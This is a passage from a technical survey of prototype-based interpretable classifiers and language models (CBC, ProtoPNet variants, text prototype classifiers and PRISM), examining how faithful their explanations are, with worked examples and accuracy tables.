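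A prototype can also add a lot to a class's logit without helping to distinguish that class from others. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore take each part's contribution to the predicted species and subtract its average contribution to the next three species. If a wing adds −0.2 to the logit of the predicted species and −0.5, −0.8 and −1.1 to those of the other three, it accounts for 0.6 of the predicted species' lead over their average. A head that matches all four species perfectly accounts for none of the lead, even though it is the closest match in the photograph.

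### Weights that add up to one

Saralajew and colleagues changed the classifier itself, so that no class can win just by having larger weights. Their method, Classification-by-Components (CBC), revises a design from 2019. It calls its prototypes components, because they don't belong to particular classes, and it combines three kinds of number between 0 and 1:

- The detection d_k(x) measures how strongly component k appears in the input x. Without a deep network, it can be the response of a local unit.
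- The requiredness r_ck is the probability that class c requires component k. At 1 the component should be present, and at 0 it should be absent.
- The prior b_ck is the share of the decision about class c that depends on component k. The priors of each class add up to 1.

The probability for class c is

p_c(x) = Σ_k [r_ck d_k(x) + (1 − r_ck)(1 − d_k(x))] b_ck.

For example, suppose a crow should have smooth throat feathers and no hooked beak, a raven should have the reverse, and every prior is 0.5. If the detections are 0.9 for the feathers and 0.4 for the beak, the crow gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 and the raven gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. The detections are the same as the similarities in the example with free weights, where the raven scored higher.

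The 2019 version could leave components out, and it divided each class's score by the total evidence that remained. Multiplying all the evidence by 0.001 left the result unchanged, so the classifier could give a class the maximum score based on almost no evidence. Priors that add up to 1 prevent this.

They also make the scores of different classes comparable, but the closest component doesn't always decide the answer. Suppose the crow's prior is split equally between feathers, with a detection of 0.9, and feet, with a detection of 0. The crow then scores 0.45 and loses to a raven that scores 0.5 because its whole prior is on a beak with a detection of 0.5. Saralajew and colleagues show that when each class depends only on the presence of a single component of its own, CBC becomes equivalent to generalized LVQ, in which the nearest prototype decides.

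### Evidence from absent features

Researchers use "negative reasoning" for two things. In ProtoPNet, it means a match with one class lowers the score of another. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* describes a network that starts with negative weights that have this effect and later shrinks them. In CBC, negative reasoning means the absence of a feature raises a class's score.

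NP-ProtoPNet, which Singh and Yow introduced in 2021 and tested on X-rays for signs of Covid-19, also uses missing features as evidence. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) warns that the network's answers can depend mostly on ruling classes out. For example, its confidence may be high that an image doesn't look like classes A, B or C, but only mild that it looks like D.

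Absent features matter most when one class has all the features of another and at least one more. Suppose species A and B share four features and only A has a fifth. The model gives equal weight to the features it uses for a given species, and it detects every feature perfectly.

| Bird | Evidence used | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present features | 1 | 1 |
| B | Present features | 0.8 | 1 |
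| A | Present and absent features | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | Present and absent features | 0.8 | 1 |

If only present features count, a bird of species A gets the maximum score for both species, because it has every feature of B. Changing the weights can't put A ahead as long as each species' weights add up to 1. The tie disappears once the absence of the fifth feature counts as evidence for B. Saralajew and colleagues use a similar pair of classes to argue that counting only present features treats the two classes unequally.

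They then compared three classifiers with the same ConvNeXt backbone. The table gives accuracy on photographs of birds, cars and pets.

| Classifier | Evidence used | Weights | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | Present features | No upper limit | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Restricted CBC | Present features | Add up to 1 | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |
| CBC | Present and absent features | Add up to 1 | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |

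Saralajew and colleagues attribute CBC's accuracy to its use of absent features. But PIP-Net classifies 84.3% of the birds correctly without using them. The fall to 28.6% therefore comes from excluding absent features and restricting the weights at the same time. With free weights, species A can have a higher total than B, which breaks the tie. CBC's advantage was also smaller with a ResNet-50 backbone, where it rarely used absent features. It classified 83.3% of the birds correctly, against 82.0% for PIP-Net.

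Rymarczyk and colleagues object to using absent features as evidence because ruling features out takes people much longer as the number of categories grows, and makes mistakes on completely new inputs more likely. CBC's formula supports the second objection. If an input is far from every component, all the detections are close to zero, and a class's probability is the share of its prior that depends on absent features. A class with a share of 80% would get a probability of 0.8 for an input unlike anything in the training data. This share acts as a bias, and a bias can also remove an RBF network's guarantee of low confidence far from every centre.

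A missing feature may also be unrelated to the object. One trained CBC counted the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal, since cardinals in the dataset often appear away from the coast. A cardinal photographed beside a lake would lose that evidence.

### What the constraints cost

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much these constraints hurt performance on the MNIST digits, using classifiers that work directly on the pixels with 20 components or prototypes. The classifiers in the last column use tangent distance instead of ordinary distance, which means they ignore variation along a learned surface through each prototype.

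| Classifier | Weights | Ordinary distance | Tangent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | Free | 92.2% | 97.8% |
| Constrained RBF network | Present features only, add up to 1 | 77.3% | 92.1% |
| CBC | Present and absent features, add up to 1 | 87.4% | 95.9% |
| Generalized LVQ | None, nearest prototype decides | 80.5% | 94.1% |

With ordinary distance, the constraints lowered the RBF network's accuracy by 14.9 points, and CBC was 10.1 points more accurate than the constrained network. Absent features may not explain all of that improvement, because CBC also had two sets of weights per class and a different training loss. With a better distance, the constraints reduced accuracy less, and CBC came within two points of the unconstrained network.

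The loss function seems to matter even more. Saralajew and colleagues also trained the constrained RBF network with one width shared by all components and a loss meant to make it robust to small changes in the input. It reached 91.7%, almost the same as the free network's 91.9% with a shared width. So the 77.3% result reflects one way of training the network more than the constraints themselves.

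People can read the resulting classifiers fairly directly. A version of CBC that compares small patches of each digit learned two descriptions of a seven. The American form should have an upper right corner and no circles, which helps distinguish it from a nine. The European form should have a bar across the middle.

The deep version of CBC is harder to interpret, and Saralajew and colleagues call it, like other deep prototype networks, partially interpretable at best. For one photograph of a fish crow, the largest single contribution counted towards "raven" and came from a component they couldn't interpret. CBC still classified the bird as a fish crow, because several smaller contributions together outweighed the one for "raven".

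### How many prototypes guarantee the answer

A list of prototypes fully explains an answer only if every possible image that fits the list would get the same answer. Soria and colleagues call such a list an abductive latent explanation.

Their simplest method adds prototypes to a list, starting with the most similar. The score of every prototype not on the list must lie between zero and the lowest score on it. The method gives these unlisted scores the values that most favour a rival class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list guarantees the answer. If not, the method adds another prototype.

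Applied to the two invented penguin images, whose closest prototype was a royal penguin's beak in both cases, the method gives these worst-case totals:

| Image and prediction | Prototypes listed | Predicted species | Other species | Answer guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, royal | 1 | 120 | 216 | No |
| A, royal | 2 | 95 | 81 | Yes |
| B, emperor | 1 | 0 | 200 | No |
| B, emperor | 2 | 70 | 185 | No |
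| B, emperor | 3 | 130 | 170 | No |
| B, emperor | 4 | 130 | 110 | Yes |

For image A, the second prototype on the list is an emperor's neck patch, which is evidence for the wrong species. Its score of 3 completes the explanation because none of the remaining scores can be higher than 3, which is too low for "emperor" to win.

Two further methods use the fixed distances between prototypes. If two prototypes are 5 apart and a patch is at a distance of 1 from the first, it must be at least 4 from the second, so its ProtoPNet score for the second can't exceed about 0.06. Knowing a patch's distances to two prototypes places it where the spheres around them meet, which limits its possible distances to the others. Both methods collect distances between single patches and prototypes until those distances guarantee the answer, then remove any that aren't needed for the guarantee.

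Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes that the first method needed.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
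| Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

ProtoPNet explanations usually show about ten prototypes, but the average number needed is below that only for the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all such explanations from their networks are misleading. The averages don't quite prove that, because a few very long lists can raise an average, and ten prototypes may have been enough for many of the correctly classified cars. Some lists may also be longer than necessary, because the method allows combinations of hidden scores that no photograph would produce.

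Using the distances between prototypes didn't make the lists readable. The method based on single distances needed 671 of them on average for correctly classified birds, and all 98,000 for wrongly classified ones. Soria and colleagues regard the size of these explanations as both a finding about prototype networks and a limitation, because nobody can make practical use of thousands of facts about one photograph. They suggest that a long list could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain. Wrong predictions probably have longer lists partly because the winning class has only a narrow lead over the runner-up, and users could see that lead directly from the logits.

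In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to networks that use cosines, Gaussian clusters or PIP-Net's channels. For example, if two prototypes are at right angles and a patch has a cosine of 0.9 with one, its cosine with the other can't exceed 0.44. They point out that showing a fixed number of prototypes can't guarantee the answer, because nobody can know in advance how many an image will need.

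A less demanding standard is to show the prototypes that account for most of the score. *Deep Prototype Learning* describes a network by Nicolson and colleagues that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. After they removed small weights, four prototypes covered about 80% of the network's reasoning on average. When ten clinicians tried the system, seeing its predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding the explanations did not reduce it significantly further.

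### Switching the prototypes off

All these methods assume that the answer depends only on the prototypes. Some medical networks combine the prototypes' output with that of a second path, such as an ordinary classifier applied to the whole image. A list of prototypes can then describe the prototype path accurately even if the final answer depends mostly on the second path.

*Deep Prototype Learning* recommends switching off the prototype path and measuring how much the prediction changes. Suppose the ordinary classifier gives cancer a 5-point lead on a mammogram, and the prototypes add 1 point to that lead. Cancer would still lead without the prototypes, so showing a matching tumour beside the mammogram would be a poor explanation of the diagnosis.

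The survey concludes that the prototypes don't drive a prediction if switching them off leaves it unchanged. This is too strong when the prototypes and the ordinary classifier support the same answer. If the prototypes add 3 to cancer's logit lead and the classifier adds 2, switching off either one leaves the answer unchanged, although the prototypes supplied more than half of the lead. A fairer test would switch off each in turn and report the change in the logits as well as in the final answer.

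Whether or not a network has a second path, the survey also recommends removing single prototypes to see whether the prediction changes, and removing the marked region to see whether the prototype's score falls. Researchers rarely run either test. Of the 101 medical imaging studies the survey examines in detail, 26 explain predictions with image parts or whole cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. One changed pixels outside the important area and measured the prototype's similarity, while the other three measured changes in the prediction. None tested both whether the marked region produced the match and whether the match affected the diagnosis.

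## Text classifiers that explain by similar examples

Prototype classifiers for text explain a decision by showing the user sentences from the training data. A language model encodes the input text as one vector. The classifier measures how close this vector is to each prototype, and a last layer usually weights these scores to get a logit for each class. As in ProtoPNet, each prototype is a list of unnamed numbers, so a real sentence has to represent it. Several of the best-known prototype classifiers for text leave out projection, the step that makes each prototype identical to its example's vector.

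### From whole reviews to passages

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which reads a text word by word and uses the encoder's last hidden state as the vector for the whole text. Its similarity score is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between that vector and the prototype, so each prototype is a local unit. The output weights can't be negative. The table shows ProSeNet's explanation for classifying the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative.

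| Prototype shown | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

Every four rounds of training, ProSeNet projects each prototype onto the nearest training text. It can also trim that text to its key words and use the trimmed version's vector as the prototype. On restaurant reviews it was 95.5% accurate, compared with 95.6% for the same kind of encoder without prototypes.

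*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses 20 prototypes to detect propaganda in news sentences. It compares whole sentences with the prototypes and passes the distances to its last layer without converting them to similarities. Das and colleagues left out the decoder used in Li and colleagues' image network because it made training unstable, but they didn't add projection in its place.

ProtoPatient matches passages. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, used it to predict 1,266 possible diagnoses from hospital admission notes. A patient has 11 of these diagnoses on average, and a single vector for the whole note would blur them together. Suppose that the words about heart failure average to (4,0) and those about a fracture to (0,4). The whole note then averages to (2,2), which is 2.8 away from both and could be closest to the prototype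 of a third illness. ProtoPatient therefore computes a separate vector for each diagnosis c:

v_c = Σ_j s_cj g_j,

where g_j is the encoder's vector for word j and s_cj is the attention that diagnosis c gives to it. Each diagnosis has one prototype, and the distance from v_c to that prototype determines the predicted probability without any further weights. The user sees the highlighted words and the training patient closest to the prototype.

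*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) also weights the words by attention, but it uses the same weights for every class, so it compares one vector per text with its prototypes. It has up to 1,400 prototypes, each assigned to a class.

### Two faults in the explanations

Das and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because the prototypes feed directly into the last layer. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*. They include all three developers of proto-lm, so they are partly correcting their own work.

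Koulogeorge and colleagues found that ProtoTEx and proto-lm choose which prototypes to show by distance alone, although the last layer also weights them. A less similar prototype with a larger weight can therefore contribute more to the prediction, as in the PIP-Net example of crows and ravens. Negative weights make the choice harder, because a class can win when prototypes lower its rivals' scores, and then no single prototype stands out as the reason. The paper demonstrates this with worked examples but doesn't count how often the ranking is wrong. ProtoPatient avoids the problem because it has no output weights.

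The second fault, shared by all three classifiers, is that they display the training sentence whose vector lies nearest to the prototype, but that vector takes no part in the computation. Proto-lm's projection step only attaches the nearest sentence's text to the prototype, without moving the prototype. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its sentence in proto-lm and ProtoTEx, on film reviews and cancer abstracts, and found it was above zero for every prototype. The distance was smaller in ProtoPatient, whose prototypes start as averages of real patients.

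Any gap above zero disproves the claim that the prototype and the displayed sentence are identical, but how much this matters depends on the size of the gap. If the gap is g, an input's distance to the displayed sentence can differ from its distance to the prototype by at most g. For an input at distance 5 from the prototype, a gap of 0.1 hardly matters. With a gap of 4, the input could be anywhere from 1 to 9 away from the displayed sentence and still get the same score.

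Xie and colleagues had tested proto-lm for faithfulness in 2023 and missed this. They removed the most similar prototypes from the last layer and found that the model's confidence generally fell further as they removed more, while removing the least similar ones changed little. This shows that the prototypes matter, but as Koulogeorge and colleagues point out, the test doesn't use the displayed sentences. It would have given the same result if every prototype had been labelled with a random sentence.

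### Repairing the ranking and the examples

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose a repair called Faithful Alignment, which makes three changes:

- The explanation ranks prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, which is the weight multiplied by the similarity.
- The last layer may not use negative weights.
- After training, each prototype moves onto the nearest vector of a training example, as in ProtoPNet.

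In 2019, ProSeNet already used non-negative weights and projection, and it displayed both similarities and weights. The repair therefore mostly restores features that later text classifiers had dropped.

Averaged over several encoders and tasks, the repair raised accuracy by 0.72 percentage points for proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, and lowered it by 2.94 for ProtoTEx. The effect varied widely. Proto-lm gained 9.7 points on the cancer abstracts with one encoder and lost 5.5 on film reviews with another. The largest losses were on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives RTE accuracy before and after the repair.

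| Encoder | Proto-lm | ProtoTEx | ProtoPatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.6% → 67.5% | 66.7% → 53.0% | 64.2% → 67.5% |
| RoBERTa | 62.1% → 62.8% | 60.0% → 52.7% | 72.9% → 76.5% |
| BART | 75.1% → 74.7% | 77.6% → 63.1% | 73.3% → 77.6% |
| ELECTRA | 74.7% → 74.8% | 73.2% → 72.2% | – |
| Llama-2 | 80.0% → 80.3% | 81.0% → 81.3% | – |

With two possible answers, 53.0% is barely better than guessing. Across all the tasks, ProtoTEx lost about 5 points on average with the first three encoders but only 0.6 with ELECTRA and Llama-2.

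Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTEx suffers because its prototypes don't belong to classes, so projection can move a prototype onto an example of the wrong class. The ban on negative weights may also contribute. ProtoTEx's last layer receives distances, so a positive weight raises a class's score more the further the input is from the prototype. A nearby prototype can then favour a class only indirectly, by adding less to the scores of its rivals. Koulogeorge and colleagues applied the changes together, so their results don't show which one caused the harm. In ProtoPatient, which has no output weights to restrict, projection was the only change that mattered, and on average it did no harm.

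Using distances also undermines the new ranking. If two prototypes each have a weight of 1 and lie 0.5 and 4 away from the input, the distant one contributes eight times as much and ranks first. The user would then see the sentence least like the input as the main reason for the answer. ProtoTEx would need a score that rises as the distance falls, such as ProSeNet's.

As with ProtoPNet, a short list of prototypes can leave out most of the evidence even if its ranking is correct. If five of a class's 500 prototypes add 0.5 points each to its score and the rest add 0.1 each, the top five supply about 5% of the total.

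Projection also needs enough training examples to choose from. When Koulogeorge and colleagues gave proto-lm many prototypes but only a small part of the training data for projection, accuracy generally dropped sharply.

### Explaining one model with another

*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses prototypes to explain a language model that has no prototypes of its own. Its system, ProtoSurE, learns to reproduce the language model's classifications. It splits a text into sentences, compares each with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. In an illustration with a hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. Multiplied by a weight of 0.95, this similarity adds 0.87 to the score for "positive".

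Showing these products avoids the first fault that Koulogeorge and colleagues found, but not the second. The prototypes start as k-means centres, which training may adjust, and each is labelled with the nearest training sentence.

ProtoSurE agreed with the language models in 89.6% of cases, averaged over four models and four datasets. In roughly one case in ten, it explains an answer the language model didn't give. Wei and colleagues also compared it with four methods that assign importance to parts of the input. ProtoSurE had the best average rank (1.55, against 2.46 for the runner-up) on six measures of faithfulness, such as how far the language model's confidence falls when the important sentences are missing. This is good evidence that it finds the sentences that matter to the language model. But the language model never compared the hotel review with a prototype for cleanliness, so that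 part of the explanation describes only ProtoSurE.

### What the two sentences have in common

The repair makes the displayed sentence the one the classifier used, but it doesn't explain why the encoder placed the input close to that sentence. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a high similarity score may reflect the same meaning, a related topic or shared words. Two reviews could therefore be close because both complain about slow service or because both mention pizza. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that their repaired classifiers are only as interpretable as the language model they are built on.

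When the examples are whole sentences, it is harder to tell what a match is based on, because a sentence usually contains several ideas. One ProtoTEx example is a sentence about a scandal that set off a "feeding frenzy", which the classifier correctly labels as propaganda. The training sentences shown beside it include one that calls an investigation a "witch hunt" and another that casts doubt on the FBI. Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases in their paper, but note that the model didn't produce the highlights. Without the highlights, a reader might think the match was about politics or criminal investigations.

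In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) delete words to find which ones make an input similar to a prototype. They remove whichever word lowers the similarity most, repeat this up to ten times and show the smallest set of words that accounts for 75% of the total drop. They do the same for the prototype's sentence, so the highlighted words in a prototype can change with the input. On film reviews, removing the highlighted words from the input lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 points, while keeping only those words lowered it by 2.6. For an older classifier that selects its own key words, the drops were 19.1 and 5.8 points. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because both the method and the test measure the effect of deleting words. The highlights also show which words mattered, but not what information the encoder extracted from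 them.

*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) instead matches phrases from the start. It gives the example "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable", where a prototype for the whole sentence captures only the general sentiment. For each prototype, ProtoLens finds the best-matching stretch of text and encodes it separately, much as IsoPartFormer isolates the parts of a bird. The rest of the review can affect which words ProtoLens selects, but not the vector for those words. On IMDb film reviews, ProtoLens was 90.3% accurate, compared with 86.3% for ProSeNet.

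However, training pulls each ProtoLens prototype towards the average of three training sentences, and the average may match none of them. The last layer is an ordinary logistic regression, which allows negative weights. ProtoLens can therefore still have both of the faults that Koulogeorge and colleagues describe, even though its matches are more precise.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes another approach, in which each coordinate of a text's vector is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, two texts about education and medical care both get "yes" for questions about those subjects, but only one gets "yes" for a question about numerical thresholds. A prototype classifier built on such vectors could list the questions on which the input and the example agree. The user would still have to trust the model that answers the questions.

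### What readers learn from the examples

Ming and colleagues tested whether people find ProSeNet's matches similar. Participants read a review and chose which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment. The classifier's closest prototype was the most popular choice for 61.8% of the questions, excluding those where most people answered "none of the above". Individual participants agreed with the most popular choice 66.7% of the time, so the classifier did nearly as well as a typical person. But the other two prototypes were chosen at random, which made the task easier than choosing among several close matches.

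With proto-lm, people shown the five most similar examples correctly predicted the model's answer for 90% of film reviews, and for 92% of questions paired with a sentence that might answer them. With random examples, they were right for 42.3% and 48.7%. But the model itself classified about 97% of the reviews correctly, so anyone who judged a review correctly would nearly always match the model's answer. The similar examples also mostly share the predicted class, which reveals the answer. They came from before the repair, so they helped people predict the model's answers even though the model hadn't used them.

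The examples helped less with propaganda, which is harder for people to recognise. Das and colleagues collected 540 responses about 20 sentences, 10 of which ProtoTEx had misclassified. People correctly predicted ProtoTEx's answer 50% of the time when shown its own examples and 43.3% of the time when shown random ones, while guessing would give 40%. In a separate task, they judged whether a sentence was propaganda.

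| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 59% |
| Random examples | 44% |
| Model's examples and answer, model right | 84% |
| Model's examples, model wrong | 38% |
| Model's examples and answer, model wrong | 26% |

When the model was wrong, its examples made people less accurate than they were with no help at all.

Two doctors reviewed ProtoPatient's output for 20 admission notes. They found 17 of 23 prototypical patients helpful for a diagnosis. The unhelpful ones included cases of very rare conditions and patients very different from the one at hand. The doctors also judged the highlighted words mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correctly predicted diagnoses and for 50 of 71 incorrectly predicted ones. Some of the patients with incorrect predictions may have had real risk factors for an illness they didn't turn out to have. Even so, relevant highlights were only weak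 evidence that a prediction was correct.

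## Language models built with prototypes

A text classifier chooses among a few classes, but a model that generates text must score every token in its vocabulary at every step. ProtoPNet's last layer needs a weight for each pair of prototype and class, so with 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it would need over 800 million weights. That is about half the size of an entire model with 1.6 billion parameters. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a design called PRISM, which avoids adding these weights by placing the prototypes among the hidden states and reusing the language model's existing output weights.

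### How PRISM splits a prediction

An ordinary transformer first computes the final hidden state z for the current position. PRISM then takes the cosine of the angle between z and each prototype, replaces negative values with zero and keeps the k largest. These are the activations a_i. The logits are

Wz = Wr + Σ_i a_i Wp_i, where r = z − Σ_i a_i p_i.

Here W holds the output weights, p_i is a prototype, and the sums run over the k active prototypes. Each Wp_i is a fixed list with one score per token, so a prototype always favours the same next tokens, and its activation sets how strongly. The residual r is the part of z that the prototypes don't capture.

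In one example, 16 prototypes become active when a children's story reaches the words "it can be fixed with a little". Ley and colleagues show four of them.

| Prototype | Their description | Next tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | Idiom or phrase | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Abstract ways to repair something | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

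The logit for "help" comes mainly from P76 and P497, and the logit for "bit" mainly from P605. A single column combines the other 12 prototypes and the residual. The user can also see training contexts close to each prototype.

PRISM's split of z into prototype contributions and a residual is exact, but it would be exact for any set of vectors. Suppose z is (3,4) and the only prototype is (0,4). Their cosine is 0.8, so the prototype contributes (0,3.2) and the residual is (3,0.8). With (4,0) as the prototype instead, the contribution would be (2.4,0) and the residual (0.6,4). Both pairs add up to (3,4) and give the same logits. In ProtoPNet, a different prototype changes the scores that the last layer receives, but PRISM's predictions depend only on z unless someone edits them. The prototypes affect z only through training, which rewards hidden states that a few prototypes can rebuild.

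As in Deformable ProtoPNet, the region where a prototype responds strongly is a cone. The transformer ends with a normalisation step that gives hidden states similar lengths, so the cone probably works much like a neighbourhood. But the top-k rule has no minimum similarity, so an unfamiliar hidden state still activates its closest prototypes, even if none of them is very close.

By contrast, the named-concept layer that Madsen and colleagues built into Steerling-8B has no centres.

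### What clustering changes

PRISM's training adds three terms to the usual loss for predicting the next token. One penalises the squared length of the residual. The other two, which resemble R₁ and R₂ in Li and colleagues' digit classifier, pull each prototype towards its closest hidden state and each hidden state towards its closest prototype. Ley and colleagues measure the result as coverage, the cosine between a prototype and its closest hidden state in held-out text, averaged over all prototypes.

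They tested these terms with a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the table, the rank is the position of the correct next token in an active prototype's list of favoured tokens, weighted by each prototype's contribution. A low rank means the prototypes are specific.

| Setting | Loss | Coverage | Rank | Added loss without prototypes | Added loss without residual |
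|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering, k = 16 | 1.244 | 0.179 | 61.6 | 7.92 | 0.61 |
| Clustering, k = 16 | 1.251 | 0.987 | 15.4 | 8.08 | 0.64 |
| Clustering, k = 8 | 1.253 | 0.989 | 5.3 | 7.57 | 0.95 |
| Clustering, k = 64 | 1.246 | 0.987 | 43.1 | 8.94 | 0.20 |

Clustering reduced the typical angle between a prototype and its closest hidden state from about 80 degrees to 9, and hardly changed the loss. But the clustering terms reward something very close to coverage, so its rise mainly shows that the training worked. The fall in rank is better evidence, because no term rewards it directly. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

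The last two columns give a version of the switch-off test for networks with a second path. An added loss of 8.08 means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 3,200 on average, compared with 1.9 for an added loss of 0.64, so the prototypes supply most of each prediction. But the model without clustering gets almost the same result, even though its vectors are far from any real hidden state. The test therefore shows that a few vectors can rebuild most of z, which the penalty on the residual rewards, but it doesn't show that these vectors are typical cases.

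Many prototypes are also less specific than the examples suggest. After clustering, 73% of randomly chosen pairs of tokens shared at least one active prototype. If the model used all 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently, about 22% would. Some prototypes must therefore be active for a large share of tokens, which makes it hard to see what typical case they could stand for.

Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to a finished TinyStories model. Their best coverage was 0.473, an angle of about 62 degrees. The prototypes supplied at most 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% when the model learned them from the start. The transformer stayed fixed in these runs, apart from a small extra layer in some versions. The experiment therefore shows that prototypes can't simply be attached afterwards, but training the whole model further might work better.

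### Accuracy at larger sizes

The larger experiments compare PRISM with ordinary models that have the same backbone and training data. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks of reading, common sense and school science.

| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 124 million | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 350 million | 46.2% | 44.9% |
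| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 760 million | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 1.6 billion | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, 10 billion tokens | 1.6 billion | 49.7% | 47.3% |

PRISM's average score is within 2.5 points of the ordinary model's in every row, but the average understates how much accuracy PRISM loses. It includes WinoGrande, where guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% and both kinds of model score only about 50% to 52%. On the Nemotron data, PRISM was 4.8 points behind on HellaSwag and 5.4 behind on ARC-Easy. It needed 50 billion tokens to match the average that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

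In the largest model, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the number of parameters and slow training by only about 3%. That model uses up to 32 prototypes per prediction. The three smaller models use up to 256, which is too many for a person to read.

### What the matching contexts have in common

PRISM has no projection step, so the contexts it displays are only close to the prototype. Ley and colleagues argue that projection is poorly suited to language, because a hidden state represents many possible next tokens while the training text contains only one. They instead treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster.

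The claim of identity is therefore only approximately true. In the TinyStories model with clustering, prototypes are typically about 9 degrees from the nearest real context, although some may be further away.

The last hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, so two contexts can count as alike because the same words could follow them, even if they are about different subjects. Prototype 8630, for example, is close to contexts that end in "build a sense of" and "cultivates in each student a sense of", and it favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Another prototype favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" after "San".

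The prototypes' labels can hide this. Ley and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each prototype from its favoured tokens and nearby contexts. The label for prototype 8630 is "psychological concepts", which describes its favoured tokens but leaves out the phrase that the contexts share. They call the labels lightweight summaries. Their published gallery favours prototypes whose tokens and contexts visibly match, so it can't be used to estimate how often the two don't match.

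PRISM doesn't mark which words in a context caused the match, but someone who sees several contexts ending in "a sense of" will assume that these words did. The transformer's attention can combine information from up to 1,024 tokens, so the cause may lie much earlier in the text. One way to check would be to give the model only the last few words and see whether the same prototypes become active, much as Tomczyk and colleagues encoded parts of birds separately. Ley and colleagues report no such test, but they acknowledge that PRISM explains only the last step of the computation and suggest adding prototypes to earlier layers.

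### Suppressing prototypes and tracing training data

Because each prototype adds its own term to the logits, a developer can subtract the terms that favour unwanted text. To reduce sexual content, Ley and colleagues flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes because their favoured tokens matched a keyword list. At every step, they subtracted five times the flagged prototypes' contributions. A second language model scored 50,000 pairs of texts, one generated with this change and one without, on scales from 0 to 2.

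The average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while writing quality stayed at about 1.0, meaning understandable text with some awkwardness or repetition. None of the 555 most explicit texts kept the top score. Of the texts that scored 0 without the change, 12% scored higher with it. Subtracting 20 times the contributions nearly eliminated sexual content but badly damaged the writing.

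This shows that developers can control the output through prototypes, but it is weak evidence that the flagged prototypes produced the original text. Subtracting a vector that favours certain words makes those words less likely even if the vector did not contribute to the prediction, and the subtraction includes flagged prototypes that were not among the k active ones. A comparison with a direct penalty on the same words would be useful, but Ley and colleagues don't report one. They do acknowledge that the keywords flagged some prototypes for ordinary language about gender. One of these favours "woman", "girl", "transgender" and "lesbian", so suppressing it could also affect harmless text.

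A finer edit changes the weight of individual prototypes for a particular task. On four benchmarks, corrections learned from labelled examples raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 43.3%. For a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the correction weakened a prototype for colour and strengthened two for electricity and heat, and the answer changed from "white light" to "heat". The same method with a sparse autoencoder reached only 40.9%, but the autoencoder had learned from 10 million tokens and the prototypes from 10 billion.

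Prototypes also help with data attribution, which asks which training examples made an output more likely. A common estimate of the influence of a training position s on a prediction q is

S = g_q · H⁻¹g_s,

where g_q and g_s are the gradients of the two losses and H describes how the training loss curves. Ordinary methods use the gradients for all the parameters. Ley and colleagues use only those for the prototypes. Since each training position has only k active prototypes, they can store a short record of each position in advance.

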